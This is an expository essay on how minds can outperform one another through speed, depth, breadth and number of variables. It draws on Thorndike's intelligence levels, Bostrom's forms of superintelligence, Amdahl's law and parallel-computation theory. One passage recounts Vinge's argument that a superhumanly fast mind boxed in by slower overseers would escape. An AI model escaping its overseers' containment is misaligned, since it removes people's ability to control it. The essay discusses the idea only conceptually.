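# Speed, depth, breadth and number of variables in reasoning, and whether more of them makes a different kind of intelligence

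## What it can mean for one mind to be better than another

Reasoning takes a mind from what it knows to something it did not know, as when a doctor goes from symptoms to a diagnosis or a mathematician from axioms to a theorem. Some minds do this better than others, and people usually call them "smarter", a word that covers several differences. One reasoner may get through the same thoughts faster than another, carry an argument through more steps, keep more rival explanations in mind, or grasp how more factors act together. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have tried to measure such differences separately in people. More recently, philosophers and computer scientists have drawn similar distinctions to ask what a mind far more capable than any human would be like, and whether it would have thoughts that humans cannot have or only more of the kind they already have.

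Four terms describe amounts in which one mind can exceed another. *Speed* is how many steps of thought a reasoner takes per unit of clock time, with the steps unchanged. *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. *Breadth* is how many alternatives a reasoner considers at once, whether these are hypotheses, moves in a game or approaches to a problem. *Variable count* is how many factors a reasoner can relate in one step, when their joint effect cannot be worked out a few factors at a time. A fifth term, *quality*, means an advantage in how a mind reasons, rather than in how much reasoning of a given sort it does.

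### One diagnosis

A man of sixty arrives at a hospital tired and confused, and a blood test shows too little sodium. His doctor wonders whether the test is misleading, so she measures the overall concentration of his blood and confirms that it is too dilute. Healthy kidneys respond to dilute blood by passing dilute urine, but his urine is concentrated, so his kidneys must be holding on to water. A hormone makes kidneys do that. The body releases it when short of fluid, but she examines him and finds that he is not. Something must therefore be producing the hormone when it isn't needed. Certain lung tumours do this, and the man has smoked for forty years. A scan finds a tumour in his lung.

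That is a chain of four inferences: the dilution is real, the kidneys are retaining water, the hormone has no normal cause, and a tumour is making it. Each inference after the first has to wait for the one before it. The depth of the reasoning is the number of steps in the chain, and a doctor who can't get past the second step will treat the water retention and miss the cancer.

Breadth here is how many possible causes the doctor considers. Low sodium can also come from diuretic tablets (which make the body pass more urine), heart failure, liver disease, an underactive thyroid or adrenal gland, or drinking far too much water. A doctor who considers only two of these may settle on the wrong one, however carefully she reasons about both.

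The number of variables she can consider together matters when she interprets the amount of sodium in the man's urine. A high reading points towards the misplaced hormone if his fluid volume is normal, and towards a failing adrenal gland if he is short of fluid. If he took a diuretic that morning, she can infer very little from the reading, because the drug itself increases the sodium in urine. She can go badly wrong if she forgets any one of the reading, his fluid volume and his diuretic use.

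Speed is the easiest to picture. Let the doctor's thoughts run ten times as fast and change nothing else. She makes the same four inferences from the same list of suspects, and ten minutes of thinking take one. (She still has to wait for the laboratory.)

Variable count is the hardest of the four to define, as the urine test shows. Medical textbooks print flowcharts for low sodium that list the checks in order: the tablets, then the fluid volume, then the reading. A doctor who follows one replaces a joint judgement with a longer chain of simple ones, so she never has to hold three factors in mind at once. Strictly speaking, only a doctor without a flowchart, or whoever first drew it, has to judge how the three facts bear on each other. If a joint judgement can always be replaced this way, variable count may just be a form of depth.

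### Two words that mislead

Here, "depth" always means the length of a chain of reasoning, and "skill" or "level" means how good someone is at a task. Everyday speech also uses "depth" for skill, as when people say that a kidney specialist has a deep knowledge of sodium disorders. But the specialist may well reason *less* deeply than a student, because long experience often shortens the chain. She has seen this picture forty times, so she recognises it at a glance and orders the scan, while the student has to work through every step.

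"Breadth" here means the number of alternatives considered for one problem. The word can also mean the range of subjects that someone knows. A general practitioner who knows some dermatology, cardiology and psychiatry is broad in that second sense, but she may still settle on the first explanation that comes to mind for a patient. The two are related, since a doctor can hardly consider a disease she has never heard of, but neither guarantees the other.

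Most writers on intelligence have used the other meanings of "better", or mixed the two kinds of meaning, so matching their schemes to speed, depth, breadth and number of variables takes some care.

### Thorndike's levels

When the American psychologist E. L. Thorndike studied what intelligence tests measured, tests such as the Army Alpha, which the United States Army gave to its recruits, combined the difficulty of the questions, the number answered and the pace of work into one score. After three years of experiments, Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues proposed separating these in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926). *Level*, or altitude, is how hard a task a person can do. *Width* is how many tasks a person can do at a given level of difficulty. *Speed* is how long each task takes. *Area* combines level and width, and is the total number of tasks a person can do.

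Thorndike's group defined the difficulty of a task by the share of some specified group of people who succeed at it. The fewer who succeed, the harder the task, provided that those who do are on the whole the more intelligent ones. Everyone must also have enough time that extra minutes would produce no extra successes. This condition removes speed entirely from the measurement of level. Without it, a task that was merely long would count as hard because slower people would run out of time.

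The result is a grid. In their illustration, 320 tasks are arranged in twenty rows of sixteen, with the easiest row at the bottom. A shaded square marks a task the person cannot do, and every other square shows the time the person needs. The highest row with a time in it gives the person's level, the number of times in a row gives the width at that level, and the times themselves give the speed. If one person does everything another does, but in less time, the group was willing to call that person "quicker" but hesitated over "better", since "better" might suggest a common scale on which a given amount of speed equals a given amount of level, and they knew of no such scale.

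Thorndike and colleagues thought that level, or altitude, mattered most, and Indiana University's short account of Thorndike's work also lists it as the most important of his dimensions. They argued that level is "irreplaceable by anything save itself", whereas other people can make up for a lack of speed or breadth. If the best available person does ten easy tasks a minute and the job calls for twenty, an employer can hire five ordinary people who do two a minute each. If the best person can do only 72 of the 144 tasks needed at some level, other people can do the rest. But if the best person alive reaches only the nineteenth level, hiring more people won't get a task of the twentieth level done.

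This argument is persuasive for a test paper, where each question stands alone, but weaker for the sixty-year-old's diagnosis. Each inference in the diagnosis depends on the one before, so five doctors cannot take one each and work at the same time. A group is therefore no substitute for a quick thinker when the problem is a single chain of reasoning. It is also not obvious that a group can never solve a problem that each member would fail at alone. The argument does provide a useful test of any supposed advantage of one mind over another, which is whether more time or more people could achieve the same result.

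Thorndike's scheme also doesn't show how people do what they can do. Someone may reach a higher level by following longer chains of reasoning, considering more possibilities, weighing more factors in a single judgement, or some other means, and the scheme doesn't distinguish between these. Of his terms, only speed corresponds directly to one of the four dimensions. His width is closer to the range of things a person has mastered than to breadth as defined here, and his altitude is the "level of skill" that people often mean by "deep".

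### Weak and strong superhumanity

Thorndike imagined hiring an intellect from Mars that could learn to prevent war as Jenner had learned to prevent smallpox. Seventy years later, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would probably produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Some people hoped to keep such a mind safely shut in and use only its answers. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out over a few years of your own time.

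The prisoner in that story is an ordinary human with an enormous supply of time. Vinge called this *weak superhumanity*. By *strong superhumanity* he meant something that a mind of human ability could not gain just by running faster. His example was a dog's mind, which might never arrive at a human insight even if it ran very fast. He admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak form, but that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong one.

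Vinge's definition thus separates speed from every other way a mind might be better, including depth, breadth and number of variables. Shanahan (2012) set a much stricter requirement. For an artificial mind to count as having significantly greater cognitive sophistication than a human, it must not be achievable simply by making a human-level system faster, larger "in any relevant sense", or more numerous. A mind that holds twenty diseases in view where a human holds five, and is otherwise the same, is plausibly just a larger human mind, so it would not qualify under Shanahan's definition, though it might under Vinge's. Both definitions rule out some improvements as insufficient, but neither specifies what the better mind has.

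### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the most to establish the current vocabulary. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) distinguished the faster processing of machines from what he called "qualitative" advantages, namely better computational architectures and learning algorithms. He thought these were harder to predict than gains in processing power and memory, and possibly more important. His 2014 book of the same title turned this contrast into a classification. The book defines a superintelligence, as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

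The book's third chapter describes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it does best on work that divides into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it need not be faster or better than humans at the things they can do. Bostrom explained this form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between a person with some cognitive capability and a person who lacks it.

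He then distinguished two senses of what each form could achieve. A system's *direct reach* covers the tasks it can carry out itself, and this differs between the forms. Collective intelligence suits a search that thousands can share, while speed suits a long argument in which each step depends on the one before. A system's *indirect reach* also includes whatever it could accomplish by first creating a system of another form. A fast mind could spend a subjective century designing a mind of higher quality, then give it the problem. A well-organised collective could do the same, and a quality superintelligence could build faster hardware. Bostrom held that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others.

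Indirect reach may be what matters for forecasting what such systems might eventually do to the world, but it is much less informative about how they reason. A builder who cannot lift a steel beam can put up a crane that does, without becoming any stronger. Similarly, a fast human-like mind that designs a different sort of mind does not thereby come to think as that mind does, or even to follow its reasoning. The claim of equal reach also assumes a mind that can already design other minds, so it does not cover one that cannot, however fast it runs.

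### Ways of being better

Grace suggested that Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are all ways in which intelligence can be better, so the chapter's question is slightly different from the one in its title. Forms of superintelligence could also vary in other ways, such as whether they are copies of human brains or whether they are kind. She compared Bostrom's three forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

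The collective form looks out of place here, since Grace saw it mostly as a way to be faster or to do better things. Compared with one fast mind, a group can only work on tasks that split into parallel pieces, it loses effort to communication, and it cannot finish any single piece as quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one. She concluded that a comparable speed intelligence should do at least as well as a collective one at anything. The best counterexample she found was that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches, but she answered that a single fast mind could also try different approaches, one after another. That answer is partly fair, but it assumes that the mind can drop its own habits and take up someone else's, an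 ability that more speed does not provide.

She had a different problem with quality. It is clear what it means to multiply speed or the number of workers by ten, but it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be, partly because a mind's quality might improve in several different ways.

Of the four dimensions, speed is a separate form in Bostrom's scheme, and breadth roughly fits the collective form, since many heads can pursue many hypotheses at once. Depth and number of variables fit neither form, but they may be what "quality" consists of. If so, a mind that follows chains of a thousand steps and relates fifty factors in one judgement would look to humans much as humans look to dogs. Quality would then be an amount, and it would make sense to talk of multiplying it. Or quality may be something further, which no increase in any of the four would produce.

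Deciding between these requires answering two questions. The first is whether the four dimensions can be separated, in theory and in measurement, or whether they substitute for each other so freely (as when the flowchart replaces a three-way judgement with a chain) that they are a single resource. The second is whether a mind that gained enormously along one or all of them would reason in a different way from us, or would only do more of the same kind of reasoning.

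## Speed: the same thinking in less time

A doctor whose thoughts ran ten times as fast would reach the same diagnosis sooner. A faster mind would also fail at the same problems. Suppose a woman would give up on a logic puzzle after forty minutes of making no progress. If every process in her brain ran twice as fast, she would still give up, but after twenty minutes.

The invariance argument is the main reason for thinking that speed cannot change what kind of reasoner a mind is. A mind's state at each step depends on its state at the step before and on any information that arrives in between. If one step takes the original mind a time *t*, a mind running *k* times as fast takes *t/k*. The fast mind reaches its hundredth state after 100*t/k* instead of 100*t*, but that state and the ninety-nine before it are the same as the original's. With no deadline, the two minds therefore solve exactly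 the same problems, and take the same number of steps to solve each one.

The argument holds only if every part of the mind speeds up by the same factor, including forgetting and boredom, and if information arrives at the same points in the sequence of thoughts. A logic puzzle meets the second condition because everything the woman needs is on the page from the start, but most of what people think about does not meet it.

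### When the clock matters

The clearest exception is a deadline. A mind that runs *k* times as fast gets through *k* times as many steps before the deadline, so it can finish problems that the original would have had to abandon. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, retells a case collected by the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. It did very little, because the fire was in a basement that the lieutenant didn't know existed. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, yet a fire that hot should have been louder. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left.

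Sotala suggests that the lieutenant might have worked this out, given time. A lieutenant who thought a hundred times as fast would have had that time while still standing on the floor. He would have reasoned the same way as an ordinary lieutenant at home that evening, but he would not have had to rely on a hunch.

A lifetime is also a deadline. A researcher with forty working years cannot finish a line of thought that takes four hundred, but at ten times the speed she can. (This assumes that she doesn't also age ten times as fast. If she does, she gains nothing.)

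In a contest, speed matters relative to the opponent's. A chess player whose mind runs at double speed gets ten minutes of thought out of a five-minute clock, while her opponent gets five. The extra time will rarely make her play worse, though how much further ahead it lets her see is a question about depth. If her opponent speeds up equally, both play better and neither gains an edge. Speed also matters when the world is changing, because an answer can come too late. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to work out.

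Information can also decay inside the mind. In *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (1996), the psychologist Timothy Salthouse used this decay, along with time limits, to explain why older adults, who process information more slowly, also do worse on tests that don't seem to be about speed. By his *limited time mechanism*, someone who takes too long over the early operations in a task has too little time left for the later ones. By his *simultaneity mechanism*, the results of the early operations fade before the person needs them. For example, someone multiplying 47 by 36 in their head may work out that thirty 47s are 1,410, then that six 47s are 282, and find they have forgotten the 1,410. Extra time doesn't help, because the number fades even when there is no time limit.

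The simultaneity mechanism is consistent with the invariance argument, even though it makes a slow thinker fail at a task that has no deadline, because it depends on one part of the mind slowing down relative to another. Suppose that a partial result lasts eight seconds in memory and each operation takes two seconds, so that a person can complete four operations before the first result fades. If only the operations become twice as fast, she can complete eight. If the whole mind becomes twice as fast, results last four seconds and operations take one, so she can again complete only four. Uniform acceleration therefore doesn't help her with the multiplication, unless she writes the 1,410 on paper, where it doesn't fade any faster than before. If operations speed up more than forgetting does, she can also hold more partial results in mind together, which bears on how many variables she can handle.

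### Who would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what a vast increase in speed would look like to those who went through it and to those who watched. He thought that writers on the idea of a "singularity", in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating rate, did not distinguish a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. To see whether the first would cause the second, he imagined a virtual world populated by software minds, such as scans of human brains.

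If the extra computing power speeds up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants notice no intelligence explosion, because their clocks, neighbours and thoughts all speed up together. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, where everything would seem to slow down and people would look "slower (but not dumber)". To the people outside, the inhabitants' affairs would become too fast to follow. For a while the outsiders could make recordings and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind, until their equipment could no longer keep up.

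The result changes if the mind and its surroundings speed up by different amounts. Speeding up the mind alone is equivalent to slowing down everything around it. The mind has more time to reflect between events, so its decisions are better reasoned, but it has less information for each hour of thought. Speeding up the surroundings alone has the reverse effect. Hutter's example is an office where colleagues are slow to answer. If they answered faster, you would get more done and decide on better information, though your own mind would be no quicker. He expected both kinds of improvement to reach a limit, because a mind of fixed power can use only so much information, and any mind can learn only so much by thinking harder about the same facts.

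Whether the sped-up mind has become more intelligent depends on the measure. It makes better decisions per event in the outside world, but does exactly as well as before per step of its own thought. Hutter asked whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers to the same inputs is more intelligent, and concluded that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw. It is easier to draw if the question is how a mind reasons rather than how well it performs, because two programs that take the same steps reason in the same way, even if one is faster.

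Extra steps also have to be useful. In noughts and crosses, a player who has learned the best strategy cannot improve, and thinking a million times faster would only let her draw sooner. Hutter used this example to show that a simple enough world could have a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, following every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer can carry it out, so faster machines can keep getting better. Whether they do depends on the program's method, because some methods keep improving the longer they run, while others reach a certain standard and stay there.

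### The fast dog

Speeding up a mind may achieve little if its methods make no use of the extra time. Vinge's example was a dog's mind run fast enough to live a thousand years, which would take about five weeks at 10,000 times normal speed. He did not expect much to come of those years, though he allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

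Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, as Hutter remarked, so the comparison between dogs and people partly supports Vinge. But his idea of strong superhumanity also requires that a mind could surpass ours in the same way, which the comparison doesn't show.

One objection is that a human mind may differ from a dog's in what it can do with more time. A dog cannot write down what it learns, notice later that its whole approach was a mistake, and invent a better notation. People can, and each result becomes a tool for finding the next. That is how they got from counting to calculus over thousands of years with brains that barely changed. A dog given a thousand years would repeat much the same day, while a person might learn to think in ways that nobody alive today could follow. If this is right, the dog example shows that a mind can be too limited to benefit from extra time,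 but gives no reason to think that human minds are limited in the same way.

The objection is good, but it assumes a lot about what a solitary mind could do. Many people with different habits of thought developed calculus, correcting each other and giving way every few decades to younger ones. A single accelerated human would have the time but not the colleagues or successors. Vinge himself guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, the rate in his story of the prisoner, one week outside is about 19,000 years for the mind. He also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

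Sotala points out that becoming an expert takes feedback as well as practice, since people who never learn how well they did can repeat the same mistakes indefinitely. He reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose members perform well, such as weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters, and professions whose members perform badly, such as clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. Forecasters do well partly because they face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster that thought 10,000 times faster would still have to wait a day to find out, and in that day it would do 27 years' worth of normal thinking.

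A mathematician can check a proof by thinking about it. Extra speed should therefore take a human mind furthest in subjects where errors can be found by thought alone, and much less far where claims can only be tested by observation or experiment. In either case, an ordinary human would reach the same conclusions as a fast human who had done a thousand years of thinking, given the same thousand years, the same information and the patience to go on.

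### Ten thousand times faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A page of its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, gives 10,000 times human speed as a figure for how fast a mind could think. At that speed, a mind would do 10,000 hours of thinking in one hour, or about 1.14 years' worth. It would do about nine years' worth in the eight hours a person sleeps.

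The figure comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and neurons. Transistors can switch on and off billions of times a second, and a neuron, according to the supplement, fires at most about a hundred times a second, so the ratio is at least ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that imitating the effect of one neural firing takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. Dividing ten million by a thousand gives 10,000.

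They acknowledge that this calculation is rough. They mean the thousand operations as a generous allowance for how the strength of a firing might vary along its route, not as an estimate of what a full simulation of a neuron would need. They also leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. There is no consensus on how much computation that takes, though they would be surprised if the longest necessary chain of operations were much over a thousand. They say an even simpler device, in which each neuron is either firing or not and fixed circuits determine what fires next, would run at the full speed of transistors, but it probably wouldn't do what a brain does, and it couldn't learn.

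There are other reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, which would cut the ratio by the same factor. The calculation also assumes enough circuits to run every neuron at once. If each processor instead had to simulate thousands of neurons in turn, the computer would be proportionally slower and would spend much of its time fetching data from memory. The figure is best read as an argument that the physics of neurons sets no upper limit on the speed of thought, not as a measurement or forecast of any machine.

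But suppose that someone builds such a mind and sets it to work on a scientific problem. Research includes waiting, for cultures to grow, for telescopes to become free or for patients to recover, and faster thinking shortens none of it. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about computers in 1967, when he argued that the part of a program that cannot be accelerated limits the gain from accelerating the rest. If *w* is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and thinking becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

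1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

As *k* grows without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/*w*. In a ten-year project with one year of waiting, *w* is a tenth. At 10,000 times normal speed, the nine years of thinking take about eight hours, but the waiting still takes a year. The project can therefore be finished at most ten times as fast, however large *k* is.

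| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 10,000 times as fast | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times sooner | 2 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| A hundredth | 9.2 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| A ten-thousandth | 10 times | 5,000 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in speed. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project about five times faster, and a further thousandfold increase in thinking speed less than doubles that. Even if waiting takes up only one part in ten thousand of the original time, which is less than an hour a year, it halves the benefit of thinking 10,000 times as fast.

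Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but a very fast thinker might change it. With years to plan each experiment, she could choose the few most informative ones, run them all at once, or find the answer in data that others had already collected. That would reduce *w* and so raise the limit on the overall speedup. Hutter's point about the sped-up mind in a slow world also applies here, since more thought for each observation should produce better decisions, up to a limit that depends on how much information the observations contain. Sotala cites an argument that this limit is often severe. Many kinds of prediction require exponentially more measurements to look further ahead, because small errors in the starting data grow with time, and more thought can't replace missing measurements. Sotala nevertheless concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence,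 since humans may be nowhere near the limit.

Waiting also matters to the idea of a speed explosion. Chalmers (2010) traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., comes to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. But if a tenth of each original two-year cycle goes on building factories and testing chips, and faster thinking doesn't shorten this, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. Speed would then rise about thirtyfold every year but never become infinite. Chalmers also notes that neither a speed explosion nor an intelligence explosion logically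 requires the other.

### Quick people and clever people

Psychologists have long asked whether quicker people are also more intelligent. They measure quickness with tasks so simple that almost anyone can get them right, given enough time. In a reaction-time task, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. In an inspection-time task, two lines appear briefly, and the researcher finds the shortest exposure at which the person can still tell which is longer.

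Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies from fifty years of this research, with 53,542 participants in total. People who did better on intelligence tests were faster on average. For some measures, the link tended to be stronger for more complex speeded tasks. Studies of relatives suggested that much of the correlation came from genetic influences on both traits.

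With so much data, the correlation is hardly in doubt, but there are three possible explanations for it. Speed may make people intelligent, perhaps in the ways that Salthouse described. The same features of a brain may make it both quick and clever. Or the speed tests may partly measure something else. Mashburn and colleagues (2023) describe a dispute between psychologists who explain differences in intelligence by processing speed and others who explain them by executive attention, the ability to stay focused on a task and ignore distractions. Someone whose attention wanders will press the button late, however fast her neurons are. The stronger correlation with complex tasks fits this third explanation, since a complex speed test begins to resemble an intelligence test. The genetic finding doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because genes could affect intelligence through speed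 or affect both separately.

Researchers can test whether speed is a cause of intelligence by changing it and seeing what happens to intelligence. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Faster, but not smarter* using nicotine, which shortens reaction times. They gave it to volunteers through the skin in a double-blind design, so neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was getting nicotine and who a placebo. Their conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports that 47 participants were each tested under both conditions. The speed test was the Sternberg memory scanning task, in which a person memorises a short list, sees a single item and presses a button to show whether it was on the list. The researchers also measured speed without relying on finger movements, by recording the delay before the P3, an electrical response in the brain that follows a stimulus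 by roughly a third of a second.

Nicotine made people faster on both measures, accounting for an estimated 8 per cent of the variation in reaction times (*p* = .026) and 12 per cent in P3 delays (*p* = .010). The estimate for intelligence test scores was 5 per cent (*p* = .078), which was not statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold. Schubert and colleagues concluded that nicotine had no effect on test performance, that this contradicts theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence, and that structural properties of the brain may instead produce both greater speed and greater intelligence.

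That is a strong conclusion to draw from 47 people. A *p*-value of .078 doesn't show that an effect is absent, and the estimate for intelligence is not much smaller than the one for reaction time, which the researchers did count as an effect. The change in speed was also small, and an experiment of this size could easily miss any small rise in scores it caused.

Nicotine is a poor way to test the effect of speed alone. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* pooled experiments on nine areas of performance and found improvements in six, with effect sizes between 0.16 and 0.44, conventionally considered small to moderate. Some of these improvements were in accuracy rather than speed, including in short-term memory for events. By contrast, Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a University of Copenhagen experiment that tested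 24 non-smokers twice and set aside how quickly they could physically respond. The researcher concluded that nicotine made people faster but worsened their performance. In either case, the drug altered more than how fast the brain took its usual steps, so a change in test scores, had there been one, would have been hard to attribute to speed.

The average may also hide differences between people. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* reports a study by Niemegeers and colleagues, who gave a nicotine nasal spray to adults aged 18 to 30 and 60 to 75. Nicotine had no overall effect on the younger group, but within each age group it helped those who had done worst on the placebo and impaired those who had done best. If nicotine affects intelligence test scores in the same way, an average effect close to zero could combine gains for some people with losses for others.

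In a later study, *Evidence for positive allosteric modulation of cognitive-enhancing effects of nicotine*, healthy volunteers on nicotine again responded faster in a test of sustained attention, and they also detected more of the targets. The study did not test whether they had become more intelligent, and nobody appears to have repeated Schubert's comparison of speed and intelligence test scores with a larger group or a stronger way of changing speed.

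## Depth: how many steps follow from one another

A faster mind finishes each step of its reasoning sooner, but it still has to take dependent steps in order. The method partly determines how many steps are dependent. Someone who adds sixteen numbers by keeping a running total makes fifteen additions, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before. Eight people could instead add the numbers in pairs at the same time, then add the eight results in pairs, and carry on until they had a single number. They would also make fifteen additions (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but in four rounds.

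### Work and depth

Computer scientists describe this difference with two quantities. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, define the *work* of a method, *W*, as the total number of operations it performs, and its *depth*, *D*, as the longest chain of dependencies among them. The running total and the pairing method both have a work of 15, but their depths are 15 and 4. Dividing *W* by *D* gives the average number of operations that can run at once, which is 1 for the running total and nearly 4 for the pairing method.

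Together, *W* and *D* also determine roughly how long a method takes when several processors share it. Let *T*(*p*) be the time it takes on *p* processors, each performing one operation per unit of time. A theorem by the mathematician Richard Brent says that

*W*/*p* ≤ *T*(*p*) ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*.

Zadeh and Santucci (2017) prove this in *CME 323*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. The lower bound holds because *p* processors can perform at most *p* operations at a time. For the upper bound, they sort the operations into *D* levels, so that each operation needs results only from earlier levels. The processors finish a level of *m* operations in *m*/*p* units of time, rounded up to a whole number, which is less than *m*/*p* + 1. Adding this bound over all *D* levels gives *W*/*p* + *D*. No number of processors can bring the time below *D*, because each level has to wait for the one before.

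Suppose a problem takes a million steps, and its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is a thousand steps long. One processor needs a million units of time, a thousand processors need at most 2,000, and a million processors still need at least 1,000. Adding more processors after that doesn't reduce the time, but doubling the speed of every processor still halves it. Similarly, five doctors could not divide the four inferences of the low-sodium diagnosis between them, because each inference depends on the one before.

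Depth in this sense is a property of the method used, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't show that the problem required one. The most extreme way to shorten a chain is to store every answer in a table in advance and look it up, but the table soon becomes impossibly large. A problem that involves 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in artificial neural networks, which can often use fewer layers if those layers are exponentially wider. The kidney specialist who recognises a disorder at a glance has something like a small part of such a table. This small part is enough because real patients resemble each other much more than they logically have to.

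### Chains that nobody knows how to shorten

Some problems seem to require a long chain of steps whatever the method. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) gives the standard way to make this precise. A method is feasible if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is highly parallel if the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* and the time grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*. Sorting a list can be highly parallel in this sense. With *n*² processors, a computer can compare every pair of items at once, then find each item's place by counting how many others come before it. The counting takes about log₂ *n* rounds, or 20 for a list of a million.

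Greenlaw and colleagues then ask whether every problem with a feasible step-by-step solution (the class P) also has a highly parallel one (the class NC). Nobody knows whether P equals NC. The main reason to doubt it is that researchers have looked for highly parallel methods for many *P-complete* problems and found none. Each P-complete problem is as hard as any in P, so a highly parallel method for one would yield a highly parallel method for every problem in P. One example is working out the output of a given circuit of logic gates from its inputs.

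Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and produces a new row in which each cell depends on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight very simple rules cover every case. Predicting a given cell after *N* rows is still P-complete, and the only known general method is, in effect, to work through the rows.

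Researchers have proved that if P and NC differ, no P-complete problem has a highly parallel solution. It is widely believed, but not proved, that they differ. Even if they do, the result only rules out a highly parallel method that solves every instance exactly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might still handle most examples that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

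Repeated squaring is a second candidate for an unavoidable chain. If you start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeat with each result, you get 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on, and the tenth number is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can find the tenth number without going through all ten steps. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Euler's theorem lets them replace that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. The repeating pattern is easy to notice with a number as small as 77, but with a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is too long to find and the factors are too hard to work out.

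The cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this in 1996 to design a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that nobody can read until a chosen amount of computing time has passed. The sender knows the factors and can take the short cut. They conjectured that everyone else has to do all the squarings in sequence, so that many computers would be little faster than one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) describes the construction and notes that no formal proof of the conjecture is known. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) takes the conjecture as an assumption.

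*Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring* (Rotem and Segev, 2020) proves that speeding up the squaring is as hard as finding the factors, for methods that use only general arithmetic on the remainders and ignore how the numbers are written. This holds even with preparation beforehand and any polynomial number of processors. The proof doesn't rule out a faster method that uses the digits themselves, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

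The puzzle also shows how easy it is to mistake knowledge for depth. A person who knows the factors can solve it in a few thousand steps, while everyone else needs a billion. An observer who doesn't know this might credit her with an extraordinarily long chain of thought.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess players and programmers measure depth in half-moves, each of which is one move by one side. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an exhaustive search *d* half-moves deep examines about 35^*d* positions. A search that runs a thousand times faster can therefore look log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.9, half-moves further in the same time, which is about one more move for each side.

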